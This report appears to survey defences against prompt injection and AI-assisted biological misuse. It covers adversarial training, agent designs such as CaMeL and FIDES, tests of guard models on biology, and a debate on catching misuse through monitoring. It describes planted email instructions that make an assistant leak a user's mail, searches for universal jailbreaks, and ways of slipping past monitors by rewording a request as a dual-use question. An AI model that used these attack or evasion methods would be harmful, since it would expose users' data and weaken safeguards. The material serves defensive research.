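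Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right response. The penalty $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's response gets further from $y$. Each $t$ is a change an attacker could make to the input without changing the right response, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of changes the developer considers. In the example, $x$ is the user's request with the mailbox, $t$ plants an instruction in one of the emails, and $y$ is still an honest summary sent to the manager. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce the damage.

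The difficulty is $\mathcal{T}$. Nobody can list every attack in advance, so developers train on the ones they know and attackers look for others.

A developer also has to find out which attacks work on its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini's robustness when the model can access a user's data through its tools and has to read text that an attacker may have written. It also reports the main lessons from this testing.

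*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which the attacker and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks, so the developer gets a continuing supply instead of a fixed collection. OpenAI says the computing power involved was comparable to that of some of its largest post-training runs (the training that follows a model's initial training on text).

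OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Hacker News (2026), on a benchmark of direct prompt injections, Sol failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, which was released four months earlier. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the two models presumably differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues use "direct" for an injection the user enters, so if OpenAI means the same thing, the figure may not apply to an instruction hidden in an email. *GPT-Red* also notes that the attacker has had less training on images and other non-text material, on attacks spread over several turns, and on jailbreaks that seek prohibited content.

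### Giving the model longer to reason

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can let it take more of them. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether extra steps alone make a model harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini and did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

In their prompt-injection test, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output a particular word. As the model reasoned for longer, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. It also approached zero when the model read several web results and the last one was hostile. This is good evidence that reasoning helps with a simple conflict, but making a model print one word is very different from making an assistant leak a user's emails.

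An assistant that reasons about the planted email has more chances to notice that the user never asked it to contact an outside address. It still has to know that the user's instructions outrank the email's. Zaremba and colleagues say a model must separate the parts of its input, have rules for resolving conflicts, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rules. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this, finding that extra reasoning adds more robustness when a model is already fairly robust. A developer that skips robustness training should therefore expect less from extra reasoning.

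OpenAI also asked 40 human red-teamers to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were nearly the same, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9. The exact shape of the trend is uncertain because the red-teamers collected only 20 successful prompts at each level. When the researchers reused prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

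Extra reasoning did little to protect against some misuse requests. An automated attacker could often reword a harmful request as a general, dual-use question. Answering that question might not break any rule, and thinking for longer doesn't make the rule clearer. The researchers therefore attribute the problem more to the gap between the test's grading and the model's policies than to a failure of robustness, though the practical result is the same for a developer worried about misuse.

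This defence requires more computing power and time for every answer, but it does not make the model less useful, since longer reasoning generally improves its other work too. Attackers can also try to shorten the model's reasoning with a hostile input, but developers can monitor for answers produced with unusually little reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller models that anyone can download, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. A company that copies this defence would therefore also need to protect those steps from attackers.

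### Keeping strangers' text away from the tools

All of these methods make a planted instruction less likely to work, but if the instruction does work, nothing in the model's training stops the assistant from sending the mail. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that someone will eventually fool the model. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

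The simplest way to follow the rule is to let the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never show it the results. A customer-service bot could work this way, but it couldn't summarize an email. A more flexible agent writes a short program before it reads any untrusted text. For the example, the program might be:

```
emails  = read_emails(topic="Project X")
summary = isolated_model("Summarize these emails", emails)
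send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

The planning model writes these three lines from the user's request alone, and ordinary software runs them. An isolated model with no tools reads the emails and returns the summary, which the software passes to the mail tool without showing it to the planner. The planted instruction reaches only the isolated model and can't add a fourth line or change the recipient, because the program was complete before that model read the attacker's email.

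An injected instruction can still change the summary. The isolated model might follow it and write that the project is finished, or add a sentence asking the manager to approve a payment. The danger is greater when the user is replying to the attacker, because any private information in the reply would go straight to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider asking the user to approve each message, which is easy at a desk but harder through a voice assistant. Even an attentive user could miss a well-hidden leak.

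*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines a program of this kind with rules about data. CaMeL labels anything from an untrusted source, and its security policies use the labels to determine which tool calls and data flows to allow (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Separating the two models protects the plan, and the labels extend that protection to the data passing through it.

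### How the labels work

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, also uses labels but lets the planner choose each step as it goes. It marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data becomes untrusted too. When a tool returns an untrusted email, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to the isolated model or to another tool. The basic rule allows a sensitive action only if the planner chose it based on trusted inputs.

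A second kind of label records who may read something. If the isolated model summarizes several emails, the permitted readers of the summary are the people permitted to read all of them:

$$R(\text{summary}) = R(\text{email}_1) \cap R(\text{email}_2) \cap \dots$$

In their tests, Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If the attacker wrote only to the user, the user would be the only permitted reader of a summary that draws on that email, since the manager never received it. A policy that strictly enforced these labels would block a leak to the attacker, but also the summary that the user asked for. Each organization needs its own policies to avoid such mistakes, and someone has to write them.

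Tasks also become harder when the next step depends on what the emails contain. If the user asks the assistant to schedule a meeting whenever an email requests one, the planner has to know whether any email does. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to "yes" or "no" and show the planner that word, which is too short to contain an instruction. The isolated model then puts the meeting's details into a variable, and the calendar tool uses them without the planner reading them. An attacker can still cause an unwanted meeting, but not an unrelated action.

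### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. On an agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded without any defence, and none succeeded when FIDES ran with its policies switched on. Without the policies, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding the untrusted text stopped most attacks but not all.

The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking. The last column gives the percentage of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

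| Environment | No defence | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent restricted by the same policies. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, while the undefended agent completed about 84%. A customer who switched from an ordinary assistant would notice that drop. Better models should narrow the gap, because some of the failures came from GPT-4o mishandling variables. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent rose from 8% to 16%.

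CaMeL has a similar trade-off. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared several defences and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models tested. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. In one category, 138 of 141 attacks succeeded with the policy checks off; turning the checks on blocked every attack, but usefulness collapsed. The same paper reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security without that loss. If other groups can reproduce this result, it would remove the main objection to this approach.

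No labelling system can fully handle a user who tells the agent to open a file and do whatever it says, because the file's instructions are then the user's instructions too. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was a case like this, and that other systems fail in such cases too.

AgentDojo also has flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the planted text replaces the bill that the agent is supposed to pay, so no agent could complete it. This makes scores for usefulness under attack too low. The figures in the table come from runs without attacks, so this problem doesn't affect them.

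### Results from outside testers in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest public test, a competition that measured models more than agent designs. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attack counted only if it made the agent take a harmful action and conceal it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

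Those rates are for single attempts, and a real attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt were independent, 15 attempts at 0.5% would give about a 7% chance of at least one success, and 15 at 8.5% about 74%. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation helps explain why Gray Swan's tracker, which allows 15 tries, can show much higher figures. The competition let attackers see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't do.

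In the competition, a model's family and training affected its robustness more than its general capability did. Across 41,824 attack runs, *INFUSE* similarly found that more capable models weren't automatically more robust. A developer that falls behind on robustness therefore can't count on its next, more capable model to fix the problem. *INFUSE* also found that hardening the agent's written instructions was the most effective single defence it tested, although the effect on usefulness varied between models. This is compatible with Wallace and colleagues' finding that training worked better than written instructions, because a company using someone else's model often can't retrain it.

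The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions and had its automated attacker insert an injection into each. The report warns against reading too much into comparisons between models, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Anthropic's Claude models and because a session recorded with one model can go oddly when another takes over.

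### How much another developer could take over

Adversarial training is the hardest of these defences to copy in full. Another developer can read how it works, but using it requires access to the model's weights, a training pipeline and a continuing supply of attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using an automated attacker to find and patch weaknesses in its browser agent, and Google describes a similar continuous search for its Workspace products. Neither company considers the work finished. GPT-Red would greatly help a competitor, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes it as an internal system.

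The instruction ranking is easier to adopt. OpenAI released the IH-Challenge dataset, and outside researchers have extended the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a version with five ranks and releases code for generating the data and training the model. Companies that build applications also have to keep their own instructions in the system message and pass in outside text separately. If they paste an email containing an attacker's instructions into the system message, a model trained on the ranking will give those instructions the highest rank.

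Developers need almost no secret knowledge to use longer reasoning as a defense, but they do need a capable reasoning model, which a paper can't provide. With such a model, they can raise the limit on reasoning length and measure the effect. Wu and colleagues showed that this can work with downloadable models.

Secure agent designs are the easiest defenses for other developers to adopt. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL treats the model as a black box, so a company can use it with a model it rents and can't inspect. Microsoft has published a tutorial with code for FIDES. Adopters still have to label their data, write their policies and document their tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the program before any output is available. The paper describes documenting these formats as a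 modest, one-time job. Adapting the design to less predictable settings takes more work. For example, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write branches in advance for what might appear on a computer screen.

This protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack, so it could help even Nemotron, which did very badly on Gray Swan's tracker, as long as the model can write a correct plan. It doesn't prevent jailbreaks for weapons advice, because FIDES and CaMeL protect an honest user from other people's text and treat the user's own instructions as trustworthy.

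## What must be released besides the method for another developer to reproduce it?

The published work on classifiers and agent designs mostly describes methods. To turn a method into a working safeguard, a developer also needs a written policy on what to block, examples to train on, a threshold for acting, tests, people to try to break the safeguard, and procedures for handling suspicious accounts and new attacks. Suppose a small company sells access to a language model that is good at biology. It has capable engineers but no biosecurity staff, and it wants to stop customers from getting help with weapons. It could download some of these components for free, but for others it would find little more than a description.

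### Policies and training data

The policy has to come first, because engineers can't label examples or score a test until someone has decided which requests to block. Anthropic published its rules for chemical weapons. Meta publishes the 14 categories of harm that its Llama Guard models are meant to detect, and defines each in a sentence or so. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for the 2025 version, lists biological weapons as one item under "Indiscriminate Weapons", with anthrax as the example. An engineer could tell from this that the model shouldn't help anyone turn anthrax into a weapon, but not whether it should help a vaccine laboratory work with a dangerous virus.

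OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a $27 million nonprofit, to build policy templates, test sets and moderation software for smaller platforms, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The templates will presumably help most with common problems such as harassment and fraud. A small platform would still need an expert to decide borderline cases in biology.

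The next component is training data. OpenAI released a general moderation dataset with a 2022 paper, but a set of detailed harmful answers about biology would be dangerous in itself, so developers have a good reason not to publish one. The small company could copy Anthropic's procedure for generating examples from written rules, but it would need a helpful-only model and someone qualified to check that the examples meant to be harmful really were.

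### Guard models

A company can avoid much of this work by downloading a guard model. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single GPU. It classifies a request or a reply, including any images, as "safe" or "unsafe" and gives the codes of the categories involved. Meta's licence allows commercial use, but companies that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must ask for permission. Free weights can still be hard to install. According to its page on *Llama Guard*, Mozilla.ai's toolkit supports version 3 but deliberately leaves out version 4, which needs extra software for processing images.

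Meta trained its categories into Llama Guard. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes a policy from the user along with the text to be classified, and reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. The user can therefore change the rules without retraining the model, and can read its reasoning to see where a rule was unclear. OpenAI also supplies a guide to writing policies (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*).

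The models OpenAI released are somewhat weaker than the one it uses internally. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right on every policy. The larger released model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%. On the 2022 moderation dataset, the released models did about as well as the internal one. The released models therefore seem to give other developers most of the internal model's quality, at least for ordinary moderation.

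It also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than a model that only reads the policy. That matters here because OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard without additional biology or cybersecurity data.

Running costs are another difficulty. The smaller model fits on a GPU with 16 GB of memory, as TechInformed reports, so a company can easily try it out, but using it on every conversation is much more expensive. OpenAI says in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of its launches. For biology, OpenAI limits the cost with a first-stage check that uses little computing power, as it does for Astra. A company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard has to supply its own first-stage check and a detailed list of threats for the model to apply.

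### A test of six guard models on biology

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* (2026) reports how well guard models recognized biological threats in tests by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. LatchBio took 33 red-team problems and 40 legitimate research tasks from its own benchmark. Many of the red-team problems disguised the danger. Guard models can't open files, so LatchBio pasted the accompanying data, such as genetic sequences, into the text. Each model classified every problem three times, and LatchBio used the majority result.

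gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral received a short biosecurity policy that LatchBio had written. The other four guards used their built-in categories. These are the results for the four guards for which LatchBio gives both rates:

| Guard model | Threats flagged | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | over 50% |
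| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

A filter that let everything through would get 40 of the 73 problems right, because it would correctly allow all the legitimate research. Llama Guard 4 got about 43 right and gpt-oss-safeguard got 37. (LatchBio also reports overall accuracies of roughly 28% for Nemotron and 0% for Shieldstral at its worst threshold. These don't fit the rates in the table, which imply about 52% for Nemotron, so the rates are probably more reliable.)

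Llama Guard 4's success at flagging threats is less encouraging than it looks, because it usually labelled them as abuse of a code tool, apparently because they contained scripts or sequence files. It applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to real threats, seemingly counting all three runs. Five of the six guards refused a project to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four refused work on a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suspects that the disease names triggered these refusals.

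gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning shows why a short policy isn't enough. LatchBio's policy allowed defensive work that gave no "meaningful uplift" toward a weapon. The model correctly classified the malaria project as defensive, then refused it because a specific engineering design would provide uplift. A policy with worked examples of permitted research might have prevented that mistake. On the red-team problems, the model usually made the opposite mistake, labeling the request benign in 84% of runs.

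LatchBio tested only classifiers that read the request. A full safety system can also check the reply, use probes and review the account, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers as adopting this strategy of combining safeguards. The test also provides little evidence about plainly worded requests for weapons, which the classifiers may catch much more often. LatchBio acknowledges that its tasks differed from what several of the classifiers were trained on, but thinks the classifiers should be able to handle these tasks.

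LatchBio had earlier found that the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI also tended to refuse routine research more often than red-team tasks with a hidden risk. Large developers don't seem to have solved this problem either, so a small company that uses a downloaded guard may be missing less than the table suggests.

### Thresholds, test sets and attackers

A classifier that produces a score also needs a threshold. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, for example, describes using the probability that the model's first word is "unsafe" as the score. A threshold that suits one company may not suit another, because harmful requests may be much rarer among its customers. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, Llama Guard 4 would flag about 8 of them and about 5,500 legitimate requests, at the rates in LatchBio's test. Developers could help others more by publishing how many attacks and legitimate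 requests their classifier flags at each threshold. Another company would still need a sample of its own traffic to choose a threshold.

Adjusting the threshold can't fix a classifier that ranks requests badly. Shieldstral gave the threats an average score of 0.005 and the legitimate tasks an average of 0.072, so any threshold low enough to catch many threats would also block a lot of legitimate research.

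A test set shows whether the classifier has this problem, provided it includes legitimate requests as well as harmful ones. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which measures safeguards for biology assistants on both kinds of request, comes with public code. But publishing a test set can make it less useful, because developers can train on it. SecureBio says it therefore withholds the answers to its private tests, forbids developers to train on any part of them, and reports only summary scores. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached the top scores on publicly described tests of dangerous biological ability, and that outsiders knew little about the quality of most others. For the small company, access to an independent tester may be more valuable than a downloadable set of questions.

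Red-teaming is hard to reproduce because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, the attackers respond to what the model does. Anthropic has published its bounty rules, including how much harmful detail an attack had to produce to count. Another company could copy those rules in an afternoon, but to repeat the test it would also have to pay skilled people for many hours of work.

An automated search is cheaper. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes one that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran on four leading models in July 2026. The search combined widely known jailbreak techniques at random and counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. Finding a universal combination cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5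 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so a model that passes could still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. But a small company could afford a search like this, and it would catch the most obvious failures. Timm and colleagues think a developer could pass with defences that others have already deployed and described publicly. They base this on what other developers have deployed, and didn't build such a defence from the public descriptions themselves.

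### Can account checks make up for a weak model?

The remaining component is how a company deals with the people behind the requests. When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were the leading models, two researchers disagreed about how much this could achieve. Aidan O'Gara argued that more researchers should work on adversarial robustness, because AI might soon help people build biological weapons and anyone could still get around a model's refusals with a jailbreak. He conceded that a decade of work had produced mostly disappointing defences, but argued that some techniques had brought real improvements and that even an imperfect defence would stop attackers who lacked the skill to invent new methods.

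Ryan Greenblatt replied that a company could prevent much of the catastrophic misuse of a model it served over an API without making the model more robust than GPT-4 or Claude 2. He later expanded the reply into Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*.

For biology, he proposed removing the sensitive material, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from the main model's training data. Customers who needed it would have to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and use a separate model that would cost perhaps five times as much. Several different automated monitors would check their requests and the model's replies, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would permanently cut off anyone caught seeking a weapon and report them to the FBI. It would also ban people for attempting jailbreaks.

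The plan relies on the idea that building a weapon takes a lot of advice, so the monitors get many chances to catch the same person. In Greenblatt's example, human reviewers can read only 0.1% of queries, and with that limit the monitors catch each harmful query with a probability of just 5%. If an attacker needs 100 queries, the probability of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{100} \approx 0.994$$

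The result depends heavily on the number of queries, falling to 79% with 30 queries and 40% with 10. Greenblatt thought an attacker would need hundreds or thousands, but acknowledged this might be a crux, since a few very good answers could conceivably be enough. The formula also treats each query as an independent chance, but someone who found a wording that reliably fooled the monitors could use it a hundred times. Greenblatt hoped to prevent this with varied monitors and by banning people before they could practise.

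Even at 99.4%, about one attacker in 170 would get through. He therefore suggested that the company shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into weapon-building were open at once.

Cybercrime needs a different plan, because a company can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that writes software and may not be able to check every customer's identity. But Greenblatt thought that keeping criminals' total queries below about 100,000 might be enough to keep the damage below $100 million. The company could estimate that total from a sample and add identity checks if it grew too large.

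O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still uses automated monitors. If attackers can fool them, the company has to pay for more human review or accept more risk. He estimated that having people read everything from a subscriber who sends 300 queries a month, at 15 seconds each, would take 75 minutes. That would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour, from a $20 subscription. Monitors that could safely dismiss 99% of queries would cut this cost by 99%.

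Greenblatt agreed that better robustness would help considerably, but thought the existing level was probably enough, because his monitors needed to catch only a small share of harmful queries. O'Gara accepted that Claude 2 could probably do this, but worried that new attacks, especially ones using images, might make monitoring harder. Greenblatt answered that some of the monitors could read only the model's text. O'Gara also noted that nobody had publicly built or tested these defences.

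LatchBio's results give O'Gara's point some support. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24% of the threats, far more than the 5% Greenblatt's plan requires, but it also flagged 28% of the legitimate research, and the plan allows for only 0.1%. Human reviewers would have hundreds of times too much to read. Anthropic's classifiers flag a small fraction of one percent of ordinary traffic, which is much closer to what the plan requires, although that traffic contains far less biology than LatchBio's test.

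The exchange is a good argument for releasing two kinds of work together. Robust monitors make human review affordable, and account procedures limit how often an attacker can try to beat the monitors. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats access control as the most consequential layer, since a developer needs it to enforce the others. (Neither helps once people can download a model. Greenblatt excluded that case from his plan.)

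OpenAI has described the steps in its account reviews for Astra. To repeat them, a small company would also want to know what share of flagged accounts a person reviews, how quickly, what evidence justifies a ban, and when to call the police. It would need a routine for handling new attacks too, such as the system Greenblatt suggests, which reads jailbreaking forums, tests what people post there, and produces new training examples for a human to approve. The company could copy all of this from a written manual, but it would still have to hire reviewers who know enough biology to recognize a threat.

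### Checking whether the copy works

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives an overview of safeguards the company could adopt. It sorts biological safeguards by whether they limit a model's knowledge, shape its responses, detect misuse, control access, or support defences elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It lists each safeguard's limitations and marks whether the safeguard appears in all of the Forum members' safety frameworks, appears in only some, or is still experimental.

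Only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in every framework. The Forum marked identity checks, which are central to Greenblatt's plan, as experimental. It also noted that refusing openly can encourage attackers to try other approaches, so a developer might sometimes be better off monitoring them quietly. The catalogue doesn't cover protection against jailbreaks, recommend a combination of safeguards, or include performance figures that a company could use to check its own version.

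To get such figures, a company has to test its model both with and without safeguards. A model that gives no dangerous help may have good safeguards, or it may simply not know enough biology. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, set out what the two tests show in combination:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What the developer can do |
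|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Refuses reliably | Probably offer the model online or for download |
| No dangerous abilities found | Often complies | Perhaps release it, but improve the safeguards before building a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities | Refuses reliably | Perhaps offer it online with restrictions, and protect the weights from theft |
| Dangerous abilities | Often complies | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

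When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, OpenAI had published results of tests for dangerous abilities on both the finished o1 model and a version that rarely refused. Anthropic had published results only for a version that rarely refused, and Google only for the finished model. DeepSeek had published no safety tests for its V3 model. Another company couldn't tell from most of these reports how much protection the safeguards had added.

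Reports also differ in how they describe the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three 2025 reports with that standard and found that each included useful details the other two lacked. Each developer could therefore have disclosed more without going beyond what a competitor had already published.

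STREAM mainly covers tests of what a model can do. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, proposed something similar for safeguards in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. GovAI recommends that developers use shared benchmarks, break down the results by type of biological risk, and include false refusals. It also recommends that they report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do once someone has. Because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers, GovAI wants separate results for each. It also wants developers to specify how safeguards will get stronger as models improve, and to give vetted researchers wider access with extra oversight.

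Without a standard like this, governments have had to improvise. When Anthropic released Fable to the public in 2026, officials who doubted its safeguards shared their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*. GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine several measurements into a judgment about which kinds of attacker a system can withstand.

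GovAI acknowledges that most current tests cover the model and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. Greenblatt's plan includes a test that could help cover these. A team of biology and AI experts, who know roughly how the defences work, would try to get answers to about 50 questions useful to a bioterrorist. The company would pass only if it was very likely to catch them first, and it would repeat the exercise with several teams.

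## How much is published, and do other developers take it up?

Publishing a defence makes other developers' systems safer only if those developers use it. Researchers have counted the published papers several times. There is less evidence on whether other developers use the defences, because developers rarely explain where their safeguards came from.

### Counting papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They defined safe AI development as technical work that makes an AI system unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They went through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They found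 80 papers and assigned each to the approach it fitted best. Nine approaches had at least one paper.

Ten of the papers (13%) were about robustness, nine (11%) were about testing models for dangerous properties, and two (3%) were about unlearning, which means deliberately making a model worse at some dangerous tasks. Misuse prevention had no category of its own. The companies published much more on using human feedback in training (39%) and on understanding models' inner workings (24%).

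These shares are only a rough guide to the work this report covers. The robustness category includes accidents, such as a driverless car failing to recognize an unusual stop sign. The count excluded monitoring of deployed models, so it might have left out misuse classifiers. It also ended six months before Anthropic published its first classifier paper.

Because companies keep some research to themselves, Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company could gain from each approach. They thought the incentives for robustness were fairly strong. A model that misbehaves embarrasses its owner, as Microsoft found when its Bing chatbot threatened users. Regulators may demand proof of reliability before they allow AI in surgery or driving, and a robust model can do higher-stakes work for customers, even if extra caution lowers its peak performance. They therefore left robustness off their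 list of approaches that companies would probably neglect, and suspected that companies were doing more robustness research than they published. They worried more about safety tests, because a company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that included bias and unreliable answers. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 from five companies and 795 from six American universities. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the work closest to misuse classifiers. That number is probably too low, partly because the study excluded system cards, where companies describe a lot of their filtering.

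They also found that, across all research on generative AI, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Citations suggest that researchers elsewhere read what the companies publish, but they are a poor measure of whether anyone deployed an idea. There was some sign that publication fell generally between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind.

At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, AI safety papers grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 (not yet including NeurIPS). Of the 2,328 safety papers accepted over the whole period, 298 were mainly about adversarial robustness, 286 about red-teaming and 199 about safeguards, together about a third of the total. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. A language model sorted the papers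 by title and abstract, so the boundaries between categories are imprecise. Still, the 199 papers on safeguards are hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of four on moderation and filtering, unless the categories differ a great deal.

The more basic objection is that a count treats all papers as equal. Anthropic's 2026 classifier paper, which includes formulas, settings, running costs and red-teaming results, counts the same as a paper on a defence that nobody will ever deploy. Counts also miss engineering that nobody writes up and anything a company releases in another form, such as a guard model or a guide to writing policies. These could easily be worth more than a hundred conference papers to a developer that wants to protect a product.

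### What developers disclosed about biology

It is better to compare what each company disclosed about a single problem. Biology suits this because four companies said within a few months in 2025 that they needed safeguards there. Anthropic said so for Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI for Grok 4 in August.

Stein-Perlman's review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed far more than Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind's report didn't specify that classifiers block harmful outputs. xAI claimed that, without any filters, Grok 4 answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% of them with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman found this hard to believe, and nobody had published an outside assessment. He also couldn't tell whether some of the companies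 kept their safeguards on all the time.

By late 2026, Google DeepMind had become much more open about its probes for cyberattacks, but not about those for biology. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covered its checks on biology requests and included an outside tester's results.

The companies' 2026 reports also differ on how much protection their models need. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of them. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for such weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier warning level, and Google deployed precautionary measures for both models.

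Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio also found a change that came after launch, by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on 2 July. In May, none of its refusals of dangerous biology questions came from a filter in Google's API. By July, nearly all of them did, which a competitor relying on the launch documents would have missed.

### Tracing a defence from one company to another

Google's probes are a good case for studying uptake because Kramár and colleagues credit their sources in detail. They cite Anthropic's first classifier paper as evidence that one language model can monitor another effectively. They also cite a shorter 2025 piece from Anthropic, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, on using probes to reduce the compute such monitoring needs and on running a probe before a classifier that takes more compute.

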